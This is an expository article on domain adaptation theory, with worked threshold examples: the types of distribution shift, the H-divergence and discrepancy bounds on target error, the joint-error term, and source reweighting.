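# Domain adaptation bounds and the limits of learning under distribution shift

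## The learning problem when deployment data differ from training data

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on data from one distribution, the source, and used on data from another, the target. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. The scanner's calibration and settings change the images, so software trained to detect disease on images from other scanners would do badly, and the hospital would have to pay radiologists to annotate new ones. Domain adaptation theory concerns what can be proved about a model's error on the target before such annotations exist, given that the model does well on the source.

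Distribution shift matters for AI systems that pursue learned goals because developers can observe such a goal only through behaviour on the inputs they train and test on. Two goals can produce the same behaviour on those inputs but different behaviour after deployment. This can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent under shift but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

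### Error, hypothesis class and a small example

Most of the theory concerns classification with two labels, 0 and 1. Each distribution is over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, and a model h assigns a label h(x) to every input. The source error err_S(h) is the probability that h(x) differs from y when (x, y) is drawn from the source distribution S, and the target error err_T(h) is the same probability for the target distribution T. For other losses, such as squared error, the error (or risk) is the expected loss.

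The learner chooses a model h from a hypothesis class H, a fixed set of candidate models. Some of a model's error may be unavoidable. If a random tenth of the labels is wrong, for example, even the best model in H may have error 0.1. A model's excess error is its error minus that of the best model in H on the same distribution, so in this example a model with error 0.13 has an excess error of 0.03.

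We use one example throughout. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis class consists of threshold classifiers h_t, where h_t(x) = 1 if x < t and 0 otherwise. The true labeling function is h_0.6. The source distribution is uniform on [0, 1], and the target is uniform on [0.5, 1].

The model h_t errs only on inputs between t and 0.6. For t = 0.65, the source error is 0.05 and the target error is 0.10, because the target distribution spreads the same total probability over half the length. The target error is twice the source error for every t from 0.5 to 1. For t below 0.5, the target error stays at 0.2 because the target has no inputs below 0.5.

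In the reverse direction, with source [0.5, 1] and target [0, 1], the error of h_0.65 falls from 0.10 in training to 0.05 in deployment. But half of the target inputs lie in [0, 0.5), where the learner has seen no labels, and the lower error holds only if the true labels follow the same threshold there too.

### The guarantee without shift, and where its proof breaks

A learner with enough freedom can fit any sample, so a guarantee needs some measure of that freedom. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label. Given two points a < b, they can produce every labelling except 0 for a and 1 for b, so their VC dimension is 1. The number of parameters is a poor substitute for VC dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of classifiers that take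 the sign of sin(ax), which have one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

Rademacher complexity measures the average case where VC dimension measures the worst. Attach a random sign, plus or minus, to each sample point and find the model in the class that matches the signs best, scoring 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch and averaging over the points. The expected score is the complexity. On two points, thresholds match both signs in three cases out of four and score 0 in the fourth, which gives 0.75. On 100 points the same class scores only 0.15. (Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, put a factor of 2 in front, so their values are twice these.)

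With no shift, either measure yields a guarantee. Zhao proves this in two steps for a finite class, where the proof is easiest to see. Let h be a model fixed before seeing n independent labelled examples from S. Each example scores 1 if h gets it wrong and 0 if not, so the scores are independent with mean err_S(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its mean, then implies that the observed error rate is off by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

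The learner, however, picks h after seeing the data, so the statement has to hold for all models at once. The second step adds up the failure probabilities of all |H| models (the union bound), sets the total to δ and solves for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

|err_S(h) − observed error of h| ≤ √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

For thresholds on a grid of 1,001 values, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.023. For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces the number of models. Redko and colleagues' version bounds the true error by the observed error plus √( (4/n)(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) ). This added term is about 0.08 for the class of all thresholds on the same 10,000 examples.

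Under shift, the first step fails because the examples came from S, so their scores average out to err_S(h) rather than to the error on T. Kouw and Loog make the same diagnosis, noting that Hoeffding's inequality only bounds how far an observed risk deviates from the true risk on the same distribution. The union bound still holds and gives a good estimate of err_S(h) for every model, but the learner needs an estimate of the error on T.

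Write the target error as

err_T(h) = err_S(h) + [err_T(h) − err_S(h)].

More source data improve the estimate of the first term but do not change the bracket, which does not depend on the sample size n. For h_0.65, the bracket is always 0.05. Domain adaptation theory largely studies what conditions could keep the bracket small.

### Three ways for a distribution to change

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y). Three simple kinds of shift arise when one factor changes while another stays fixed, and Kouw and Loog give an example of each.

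Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes while the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Suppose a pollster asks people on a city's main square whether the city is overpopulated. People who live in the centre tend to say yes, and people from further out tend to say no. A door-to-door survey would find the same pattern of answers for each place of residence, but it would reach a different mix of places. The threshold example is also a case of covariate shift.

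Under **label shift**, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, a new maintenance policy might make faults rarer without changing the readings that faulty machines give. Predictions that were correct before the shift can then become wrong. If a reading is four times as likely from a faulty machine as from a sound one, and half the machines are faulty, a machine with that reading is faulty with probability 0.8. If only one machine in ten is faulty, the probability drops to about 0.31, and the best prediction is that the machine is sound.

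**Concept shift** is a change in the correct label for the same input. Suppose a system predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications, and the people who assign the labels later decide to count more conditions as complications. The patients look the same as before, so unlabelled target data cannot be used to detect the change. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without target labels.

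These names stand for assumptions that need to be checked. Zhao considers the most common mistake in the area to be naming a shift without asking whether the supposedly stable part is plausibly stable. The classification also depends on what one counts as the input. In Zhao's toy model, each input has a core feature, whose sign always gives the label, and a shortcut feature, which agrees with the label at a rate that varies between environments. If the input includes both features, the label rule never changes, so the shift is covariate shift. For a model that uses only the shortcut, it amounts to concept shift. If the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in the source and 10% in the target, that model's error rises from 0.05 to 0.90. If the shortcut always agrees with the label in the source, we cannot distinguish this model from one that uses the core feature, however much source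 data we have.

### What the learner may see

Theorems about shift also differ in what data they assume the learner has, and a guarantee proved for one setting may not hold in another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and intended for a new user. The same example can illustrate all four of the usual settings.

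| Data the learner has | In the spam case | What the learner can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source examples only | Sorted mail from existing users | Source error |
| Unlabelled target inputs as well | The new user's unsorted mail | Also some differences between the two sets of inputs |
| A few target labels as well | A few messages that the new user has marked | Also target error, roughly |
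| Labelled examples from several sources | Mail kept separate for each existing user | How error varies from one known user to the next |

The second setting, unsupervised domain adaptation, has attracted much of the theory. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, observes that even within this setting, different works prove guarantees that cannot be compared, and treats the choice of what to measure error against as a central part of the problem.

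In the third setting, the learner can minimise a weighted sum, α times the observed target error plus (1 − α) times the observed source error. The learner discards the source data when α = 1 and ignores the target labels when α = 0. When the learner has several sources but no target data at all, the problem is usually called domain generalization.

Target labels make a large difference to what can be proved. Five of the seven hardness results that Redko and colleagues tabulate concern learners without target labels, though most of these learners have unlabelled target inputs.

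### A first bound on target error

Ben-David and colleagues describe each domain by a distribution of inputs and a labelling function, f_S or f_T, whose value at x is the probability that x has label 1. Their first theorem bounds the bracket with the total variation distance, TV(S, T): the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions give to any single event. For every model h,

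err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + TV(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| },

where E_S and E_T stand for averages over source and target inputs.

The proof bounds target error in terms of source error in two steps. The first step replaces the source labelling function f_S with the target function f_T but keeps the source inputs, which changes the error of h by at most the average gap between f_S and f_T on source inputs. The second step keeps f_T and replaces the source inputs with target inputs. The disagreement between h and f_T is between 0 and 1, so its average changes by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. Reversing the order of the steps gives the average gap on target inputs instead, so the bound can use the smaller of the two gaps.

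Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem with a larger middle term, the L1 divergence d₁, which is twice the total variation distance. The extra factor of two comes only from a loose last step in their proof, but it matters in the threshold example. The event "x is below 0.5" has probability 0.5 under the source and 0 under the target, and no event has a larger gap, so TV = 0.5 and d₁ = 1. The labelling functions agree, so the last term is zero. For h_0.65, which has source error 0.05, the sharper form therefore gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, against a true target error of 0.10. The printed form gives 1.05, which is vacuous because no error can exceed 1.

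A bound of 0.55 is loose for an error of 0.10, but in general the middle term cannot be any smaller. Suppose the direction is reversed, so that the source is [0.5, 1] and the target is [0, 1]. The distance is again 0.5. Suppose also that the true labels below 0.5 are 0 instead of 1, while those above 0.5 are unchanged. Source data cannot reveal this change because the source has no points below 0.5. The model h_0.6 has source error 0 and target error 0.5, which is exactly what the bound allows.

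Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons to look beyond total variation distance, and one artificial pair of distributions illustrates both. Suppose [0, 1] is cut into a trillion thin strips and a coin is tossed for each. The source is uniform on the strips that came up heads, and the target is uniform on the strips that came up tails. The two distributions never overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum.

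Their first objection is that nobody can accurately estimate the distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If we draw 10,000 points from each half of the strip pair, almost certainly no two points share a strip, and the data look just like 20,000 draws from a single uniform distribution, for which the distance would be 0. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves a general limit on procedures that compute an upper bound on total variation from samples. If the bound is valid with probability at least 1 − α for every pair of distributions, then the procedure must return the trivial answer 1 with probability at least 1 − α whenever the two distributions share no single point of positive probability. This holds in one dimension, for any sample size, and even if the two distributions are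 identical. A procedure that ignores the data and reports 1 with probability 1 − α and 0 otherwise would do as well.

Data can show that the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, but without assumptions they cannot show that the total variation distance between the two is small. To show a difference, one only needs to pick an event and find that its frequencies in the two samples are too far apart to be due to chance.

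The second objection is that total variation is too strict, because it counts differences that have little or no effect on how often two models in the class disagree. Two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and in the strip pair any interval has nearly the same probability under source and target, with a gap of perhaps a few millionths. If the true labels also follow a threshold, every model in the class has almost the same error on both distributions, but the bound adds 1 to the source error. Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace total variation with the HΔH-divergence, which compares the distributions only on the sets where two models in the class disagree.

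## The H-divergence bound and its joint-error term

Write I(h) for the set of inputs to which a model h gives the label 1. The H-divergence compares source and target only on sets of this kind:

d_H(S, T) = 2 · sup over h in H of | Pr_S[I(h)] − Pr_T[I(h)] |,

where sup is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if none is largest. Taking the supremum over all events instead would give d₁, so the H-divergence never exceeds d₁. Both range from 0 to 2.

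The bound on target error uses the sets on which two models disagree. For every pair of models h and h′ in H, the symmetric difference class HΔH contains the function that is 1 where the two give different labels and 0 elsewhere. The divergence for this class is

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup over h, h′ in H of | Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |.

For thresholds, I(h_t) is the stretch from 0 to t, while h_s and h_t disagree on the interval between s and t.

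Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues stated an early form of the bound in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), using d_H rather than the HΔH-divergence. Their proof applied d_H to a set on which two models disagree, a step that can fail. Suppose a spam filter must choose between flagging messages that contain a link and flagging messages from unknown senders. In the source, half the messages have both features and half have neither. In the target, half have only the link and half have only the unknown sender. Each rule flags half the messages in both distributions, so d_H is 0. But if links mark spam everywhere, the sender rule has source error 0 and target error 1. The HΔH-divergence is 2, its maximum, because the two rules never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues corrected the theorem a year later in *Learning Bounds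 for Domain Adaptation* by switching to the HΔH-divergence.

### The bound and its proof

The bound has one more ingredient, the joint error

λ = min over h in H of [ err_S(h) + err_T(h) ].

Let h* be a model that attains this minimum. It is the best single model for both distributions together. Ben-David and colleagues proved in their 2010 paper that every h in H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

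The proof rests on a simple fact about two-label classification. If two models give different labels to an input, any third model must differ from at least one of them. The same holds if one of the three is the correct label instead of a model. Averaged over inputs, this becomes a triangle inequality for disagreement. Write err_S(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source input, and err_T(h, h′) for the same probability on the target. The proof then takes three lines:

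1. err_T(h) ≤ err_T(h*) + err_T(h, h*), by the triangle inequality on the target.
2. err_T(h, h*) ≤ err_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T), because h and h* are one of the pairs in the supremum.
3. err_S(h, h*) ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(h*), by the triangle inequality on the source.

Substituting the third line into the second, and the result into the first, gives the sum of err_S(h), half the divergence, and λ = err_S(h*) + err_T(h*).

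The bound contains λ because its proof uses h* as the intermediate function, and a different choice would change the last term. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that using the target labelling function instead replaces λ with the average gap between the two labelling functions on source inputs. Like λ, this gap depends on target labels.

A learner does not know S and T, but it can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs. Let d be the VC dimension of H, and let d̂_HΔH be the divergence between two samples of m′ inputs each. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

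err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4·√( (2d·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

The 2d appears because Ben-David and colleagues showed that the VC dimension of HΔH is no more than twice that of H. For thresholds, HΔH consists of intervals, whose VC dimension is exactly 2. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the square-root term adds 0.19 for thresholds, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 1.3 million inputs from each. The factor 4 in this term could be replaced by 2, because it comes from a lemma about the whole divergence and the bound uses only half the divergence.

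### The threshold example in both directions

In the running example, h_0.6 makes no errors on either distribution, so λ = 0. The event whose probability differs most between the two distributions, "x is below 0.5", is also a set on which two thresholds disagree, so half the divergence equals the total variation distance, 0.5. A learner that returns the threshold 0.62 has source error 0.02 and target error 0.04, while the bound on its target error is 0.02 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.52.

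Restricting attention to HΔH therefore gains nothing here, unlike for the pair of distributions on interleaved strips.

The bound is loose in the running example because the supremum includes pairs of models that no sensible learner would return. The thresholds 0 and 0.5 produce the gap of 0.5, but their source errors are 0.6 and 0.1. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call such bounds overly pessimistic because they describe the worst member of the class. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, analyse one remedy, which is to take the supremum only over models whose source error is at most some r larger than λ. With r = 0.02, only thresholds between 0.58 and 0.62 remain. Two of these disagree on at most 0.04 of the source and 0.08 of the target, so the added term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.04. The bound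 falls to 0.06, close to the true error of 0.04.

Swapping source and target does not change the HΔH-divergence, since it is an absolute difference, but it can greatly change the difficulty of the learning problem. Suppose the true threshold is 0.2. If the source is [0, 1] and the target is [0.5, 1], a learned threshold of 0.22 has source error 0.02 and target error 0, because every target input gets the correct label 0. If the source is [0.5, 1] and the target is [0, 1], all source labels are 0 and every threshold up to 0.5 fits them. A learner that returns 0.5 then has target error 0.3, and more source data cannot show that a lower threshold is correct. The unrestricted bound adds 0.5 in both directions, while the localized version adds 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) argue in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* that, in general, no symmetric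 distance can capture this asymmetry.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Computing the divergence between two samples turns out to be a classification problem. Take m inputs from each distribution and ignore their original labels. Label the source inputs 1 and the target inputs 0, and let err be the lowest error that any function in the class achieves at telling them apart. If the class is closed under swapping its two labels, the divergence between the samples is

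d̂ = 2·(1 − 2·err).

To see why, take any function g in the class. It misclassifies a source input when it outputs 0 and a target input when it outputs 1. Its error on the pooled sample is the average of those two error rates, so 1 − 2·err(g) equals the fraction of source inputs in I(g) minus the fraction of target inputs in I(g). The function with the lowest error therefore has the largest difference. The divergence is 0 if the best domain classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it makes no mistakes. In the threshold example, the best rule labels inputs below 0.5 as source and the rest as target. It misclassifies half the source inputs and none of the target inputs, so err = 0.25 and d̂ = 1, as before.

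A computer can find the best threshold rule by sorting the points. Most richer classes have no such shortcut. Ben-David, Eiron and Long proved in *On the Difficulty of Approximately Maximizing Agreements* that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier whose number of correct labels is within a factor of about 1.007 of the best, so no efficient algorithm can do this unless P = NP. They proved similar results for balls and axis-aligned rectangles.

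Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study the quantity needed here for linear classifiers, which is the largest difference between the shares of two point sets that fall in one half-space. Under a standard conjecture in computational geometry, computing it for n points in a fixed number of dimensions k takes about n^k steps, which matches the best known algorithms. For 10,000 points with ten features, that is about 10^40 steps. Munteanu and colleagues also cite a theorem of Guruswami and Raghavendra that, when the number of features is large, it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some linear classifier labels almost perfectly from data on which none does noticeably better than chance. If the labels are "source" and "target", the divergence is near 2 in the first case and near 0 in the second.

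In practice, people train a domain classifier on a substitute for the error, such as the hinge loss, and put its error into the formula. This gives only a lower bound on the divergence, because training may have missed a better classifier, while the theorem needs an upper bound. A classifier that separates the samples well on fresh data is therefore evidence of a large divergence, but one that fails to separate them does not show that the divergence is small. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid part of this difficulty with efficient tests for a localized version in which one of the two models is fixed.

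In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues tried the estimate on a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The source was 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target was biomedical abstracts. They compared three sets of features: about three million raw features, a random projection of these to 200 dimensions, and a 200-dimensional projection that structural correspondence learning builds from features common in both domains.

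| Features | Training loss on source | Estimated divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The random projection made the domains hard to tell apart, but it also discarded much of the information the tagger needed, and its target error was more than twice that of the raw features. It would still have ranked above the raw features on estimated divergence alone. The projection with the lowest target error had both low training loss and low divergence.

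### What the joint error hides

The divergence can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, and the source error needs only source labels. But λ includes the target error of h*, which can't be estimated without target labels unless we assume some link between the two labelling functions. The 2010 paper notes that with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. Of the 24 entries in Redko and colleagues' table of learning bounds, 16 also contain a term that can't be estimated from the data available in their setting.

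Ordinary learning theory has no such hidden term. If no model in the class fits the labels, every model will have a high observed error on a large enough sample. The 2006 paper points out that, under shift, some model in H may fit the source labels perfectly even though every model in H is far from the target labels. A learner that has only source labels cannot tell this case from one in which λ is 0.

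A change in the correct labels between source and target affects the bound only through λ. Suppose source and target inputs are both uniform on [0, 1], but the true threshold moves from 0.6 in the source to 0.8 in the target. The divergence is 0 because the input distribution has not changed. For any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, the source and target errors add up to 0.2, so λ = 0.2. The model h_0.6 has source error 0 and target error 0.2, which equals the bound.

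The source can be useful even when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues mention the case in which every label is reversed in the target. If the input distributions are the same, each model's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ = 1 and the bound is vacuous. But someone who knew about the reversal could learn the target rule from source data alone by flipping the labels. λ measures how well a single model in the class can do on both distributions, which is narrower than whether the source contains information about the target.

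For the same reason, λ can be large even when no correct label has changed, if the class contains no good model. Enlarging the class can only lower λ, because the minimum then runs over more models, but it can only raise the divergence, because the supremum runs over more pairs. In the interleaved strips example, suppose the correct label in both source and target is 1 for inputs below 0.3 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. The best threshold is then 0.3, which has error 0.2 on each distribution.

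| Hypothesis class | λ | Half the divergence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.4 | Nearly 0 | 0.4 |
| Label 1 on at most two intervals | 0 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| Label 1 on any set of strips | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The richest class contains the correct rule, but it also contains a function that is 1 on every source strip and 0 on every target strip. The two-interval class does much better here, but only someone who knows the shape of the target labels could choose it for that reason. Redko and colleagues illustrate the other half of the trade-off with mixed source and target points. A linear classifier cannot separate them and a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the divergence is small for the linear class and large for the nonlinear one. Changing the features can have a similar effect. Zhao notes that aligning the two distributions may lower the divergence and raise λ.

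Applying the bound therefore requires assuming that λ is small, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Some tasks give good reason to believe this. For instance, words of praise and complaint mean much the same in reviews of different products.

### Mixing source and target labels

A learner with a few target labels can choose how much weight to give the source and target data. Suppose it has m labelled examples, a fraction β of them from the target, and returns the model ĥ that minimises the weighted sum of observed errors, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source. A smaller α makes more use of the source data but introduces bias, because a model's weighted error differs from its target error by (1 − α) times the gap between its source and target errors. By the earlier argument, that gap is at most ½ d_HΔH + λ.

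The choice of α also affects the noise. Compared with counting every example equally, weighting multiplies the sampling noise by

w(α) = √( α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β) ),

which equals 1 when α = β. If a tenth of the examples come from the target and the learner gives both error rates equal weight, w is about 1.67.

Let h*_T be the model in H with the lowest target error. The 2010 theorem combines the two effects. With probability at least 1 − δ,

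err_T(ĥ) ≤ err_T(h*_T) + B·w(α) + 2(1 − α)·A,

where

B = 4·√( (2d·ln(2(m + 1)) + 2·ln(8/δ)) / m ),

A = ½ d̂_HΔH + 4·√( (2d·ln(2m′) + ln(8/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

The bias term has a factor of 2 because the proof converts between target error and weighted error twice, once for ĥ and once for h*_T. When α = 1, the bias term is zero and the usual bound for learning from target data remains.

More source data reduce the noise but leave A unchanged. Up to constants and logarithms, the noise from target labels alone is √(d/m_T), where m_T is the number of target examples. Once m_T reaches d/A², this noise is no larger than A, and the bound is smallest at α = 1, which means ignoring the source data even if the supply is unlimited.

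Blitzer and colleagues tested these predictions on Amazon product reviews. The task was to tell positive reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones (one or two stars). Clothing reviews were the target, and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances each served as a source. The researchers trained linear classifiers with different values of α and compared the test error with a simplified bound,

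f(α) = √( (C/m)·(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) ) + (1 − α)·ζ.

C = 1,600 stands in for the complexity of the class, and ζ is one minus the hinge loss of a linear domain classifier. ζ is 0 for indistinguishable domains and 1 for domains that the classifier separates with a clear margin. The formula omits λ, on the assumption that one set of word weights works for all products. In the first comparison, the learner had 2,500 source reviews and 1,000 target reviews. Minimising f with these numbers gives the last column below.

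| Source | Estimated distance ζ from clothing | α that minimises f |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.780 | 0.56 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | 0.53 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | 0.43 |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.336 | 0.39 |

Weighting every review equally would mean α = 0.29, so the formula gives target reviews extra weight even for the closest source. In the experiment, more distant sources led to higher target error. The researchers also varied the number of target reviews from 250 to 2,000, with DVDs as the source. More target reviews lowered the error and raised the best α. The test error had roughly the same convex shape as f in every comparison, and the α that minimised f also gave a low test error.

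This agreement concerns the shape of the curves. The bound was useless as a numerical guarantee here, since the distance alone was well above 0.5 for books and DVDs. The full theorem would have given a much looser bound. The 2010 version of the study had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product and classifiers of VC dimension 1,601. With 5,500 reviews and δ = 0.05, the sampling term for the divergence in the basic bound is about 9.3, even though the error cannot exceed 1.

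The experiment's target samples were also too small to reach the point at which source data should become worthless. With DVD reviews as the source, the formula gives that point as 1,600/0.715², or about 3,130 target reviews, but the largest target sample had 2,500. With 2,500 reviews from each domain, the formula still recommends α = 0.91, which leaves a weight of 0.09 on the source.

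## Discrepancy distance and other divergences tied to the loss

The HΔH-divergence compares how often two models disagree. In regression, two models usually disagree almost everywhere, and the size of the disagreement is what matters. For example, if the models are the lines h_w(x) = w·x with slopes w between 0 and 1, any two different lines give different predictions at every input except 0. They therefore disagree with probability 1 under any distribution that has a density, so the HΔH-divergence between two such distributions is 0, even if their predictions are much further apart on target inputs than on source inputs.

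Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace the probability of disagreement with the average loss between two models' predictions. For a loss L, write L_S(h, h′) for the average of L(h(x), h′(x)) over source inputs and L_T(h, h′) for the same average over target inputs. The discrepancy distance is

disc(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of | L_S(h, h′) − L_T(h, h′) |.

For classification error, the discrepancy distance is half the HΔH-divergence. For any loss between 0 and M, it is at most M times the total variation distance.

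With squared loss, the loss between two lines with slopes w and w′ is (w − w′)²x² at input x. It is largest for slopes 0 and 1, so the discrepancy is the absolute difference between the average of x² on the source and on the target. If the source is uniform on [0, 1], its average of x² is 1/3. The table compares two possible targets.

| Target inputs uniform on | Total variation | Average of x² | Discrepancy |
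|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1] | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.25 |
| [0.309, 0.809] | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 |

Suppose the true relation is y = x. The flat line h_0 has error 0.33 on the source, 0.58 on the first target and 0.33 on the second. Every line has the same error on the second target as on the source, although the two targets are equally far from the source in total variation. That match depends on the hypothesis class. Mohri shows in the lecture slides *Domain Adaptation* that for squared loss and a very rich class, such as the functions built from a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

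A learner can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled samples of m source inputs and n target inputs, written Ŝ and T̂. Let R_S and R_T be the Rademacher complexities of the class on the two samples, in the version that has a factor of 2 in front and also counts matches to the opposite signs. For squared loss and predictions that differ by at most 1, the result of Mansour and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

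disc(S, T) ≤ disc(Ŝ, T̂) + 8(R_S + R_T) + 3√( ln(4/δ)/(2m) ) + 3√( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ).

For the lines and the target [0.5, 1], with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the added terms come to about 0.26. This is larger than the discrepancy itself, even though estimating the discrepancy here requires only two averages of x², each typically accurate to within 0.01 with 10,000 inputs.

### The bound and how it compares with the λ bound

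Let h*_S and h*_T be the models in H with the lowest source and target error. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, every h in H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ L_S(h, h*_S) + disc(S, T) + err_T(h*_T) + L_S(h*_S, h*_T).

The proof follows the same steps as the proof of the λ bound. It replaces the target labels with h*_T, then the target inputs with source inputs, and finally h*_T with h*_S. Mohri notes that the last term can also be measured on target inputs, so the bound can use whichever value is smaller.

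| What the term covers | λ bound | Bound of Mansour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model on the source | Its error against the labels | Its average loss against h*_S |
| The change in inputs | disc(S, T) | disc(S, T) |
| The labels | Source plus target error of one joint model | Target error of h*_T, plus the loss between h*_S and h*_T |

Neither bound is always tighter. Suppose first that source and target are identical and the labels follow h_0.6, except that a random tenth are wrong. The model h_0.6 has error 0.1, and λ is 0.2, so the λ bound is 0.3, which includes the same unavoidable noise three times. The other bound is 0.1, the true error.

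The λ bound can also be the tighter one. Let all inputs again be uniform on [0, 1]. Let the source label be 1 below 0.2 and between 0.4 and 0.5, and let the target label be 1 below 0.5 and between 0.6 and 0.8. The best source threshold is 0.2 and the best target threshold is 0.8, each with error 0.1. They disagree on 0.6 of the inputs, so the bound of Mansour and colleagues for h_0.2 is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The threshold 0.5 has error 0.2 on both distributions, so λ = 0.4 and the λ bound is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, which equals the true target error of h_0.2.

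Both bounds contain a term that depends on target labels. Their proofs also don't cover squared loss, because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. If one function in H gives the correct labels on both distributions, the proof doesn't need the triangle inequality. The maximum that defines the discrepancy already includes that function, so source and target error differ by at most the discrepancy.

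Mansour and colleagues also prove a guarantee for regularised methods such as kernel ridge regression, which minimise the training loss plus β times the squared size of the model. They compare the model trained on the source sample with the one the same method would produce from a labelled target sample. If the target labelling function is in H and the source labels agree with it, the losses of the two models differ at every input by at most C·√(disc(Ŝ, T̂)/β), where C depends on the loss and the kernel.

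### Reweighting the source sample

This guarantee improves if the discrepancy between the samples falls. Mansour and colleagues therefore reweight the source examples to minimize the discrepancy between the weighted sample and the target sample. Unlike in importance weighting, the weights need not match the ratio of target to source density.

For classification error, the weights solve a linear program with constraints for every way the disagreement between two models can divide the sample. For thresholds, each source point's weight is simply the fraction of target points that lie between it and the next source point on its right.

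With source [0, 1] and target [0.5, 1], the rule removes nearly all weight from source points below 0.5, and the discrepancy falls from 0.5 to almost 0. If the source and target are swapped, half the target lies where there are no source points, so no choice of weights can bring the discrepancy below 0.5.

For squared loss and the class of lines, any weights that give the source an average x² of 0.583 make its discrepancy from the distribution on [0.5, 1] zero. With several input features, the method compares the matrices of second moments (the averages of products of two features) and minimises the largest absolute eigenvalue of their difference. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves efficiently.

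In one of their experiments, the source inputs were normally distributed around −1 and the target inputs around +1, both with standard deviation 2. The correct label was 1 between −1 and 1. The hypothesis class allowed only a single cut, so no model could label every input correctly. Training on the original sample put the cut at −1, which mislabels about half the target inputs. Training on the reweighted sample put it at +1, which mislabels about 16% of them, as calculated from the normal distribution.

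But the weights depend only on inputs, so the method may give more weight to source examples whose labels are wrong for the target. Suppose the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the correct target rule is h_0.6. The source labels follow the same rule, except that inputs between 0.8 and 0.9 have label 1. The target input distribution matches the source's, except that it has probability 0.1 instead of 0.2 between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.2 instead of 0.1 between 0.8 and 0.9.

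| | Original source | Reweighted source |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with the lowest training error | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Training error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Discrepancy | 0.1 | 0 |
| λ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Target error | 0 | 0.3 |

Without target labels, the learner sees the same training error and a lower discrepancy, while the target error rises from 0 to 0.3. The λ bound is 0.3 in both columns because λ rises by as much as the discrepancy falls. This cannot happen if a single model in H labels both distributions correctly, since λ is then 0 under every weighting.

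### Less pessimistic discrepancies

Mohri criticises his own method because the discrepancy depends on the worst pair of models and minimising it is too conservative. In the running threshold example, that pair gives a discrepancy of 0.5. Later versions reduce the discrepancy by taking the maximum over a smaller set.

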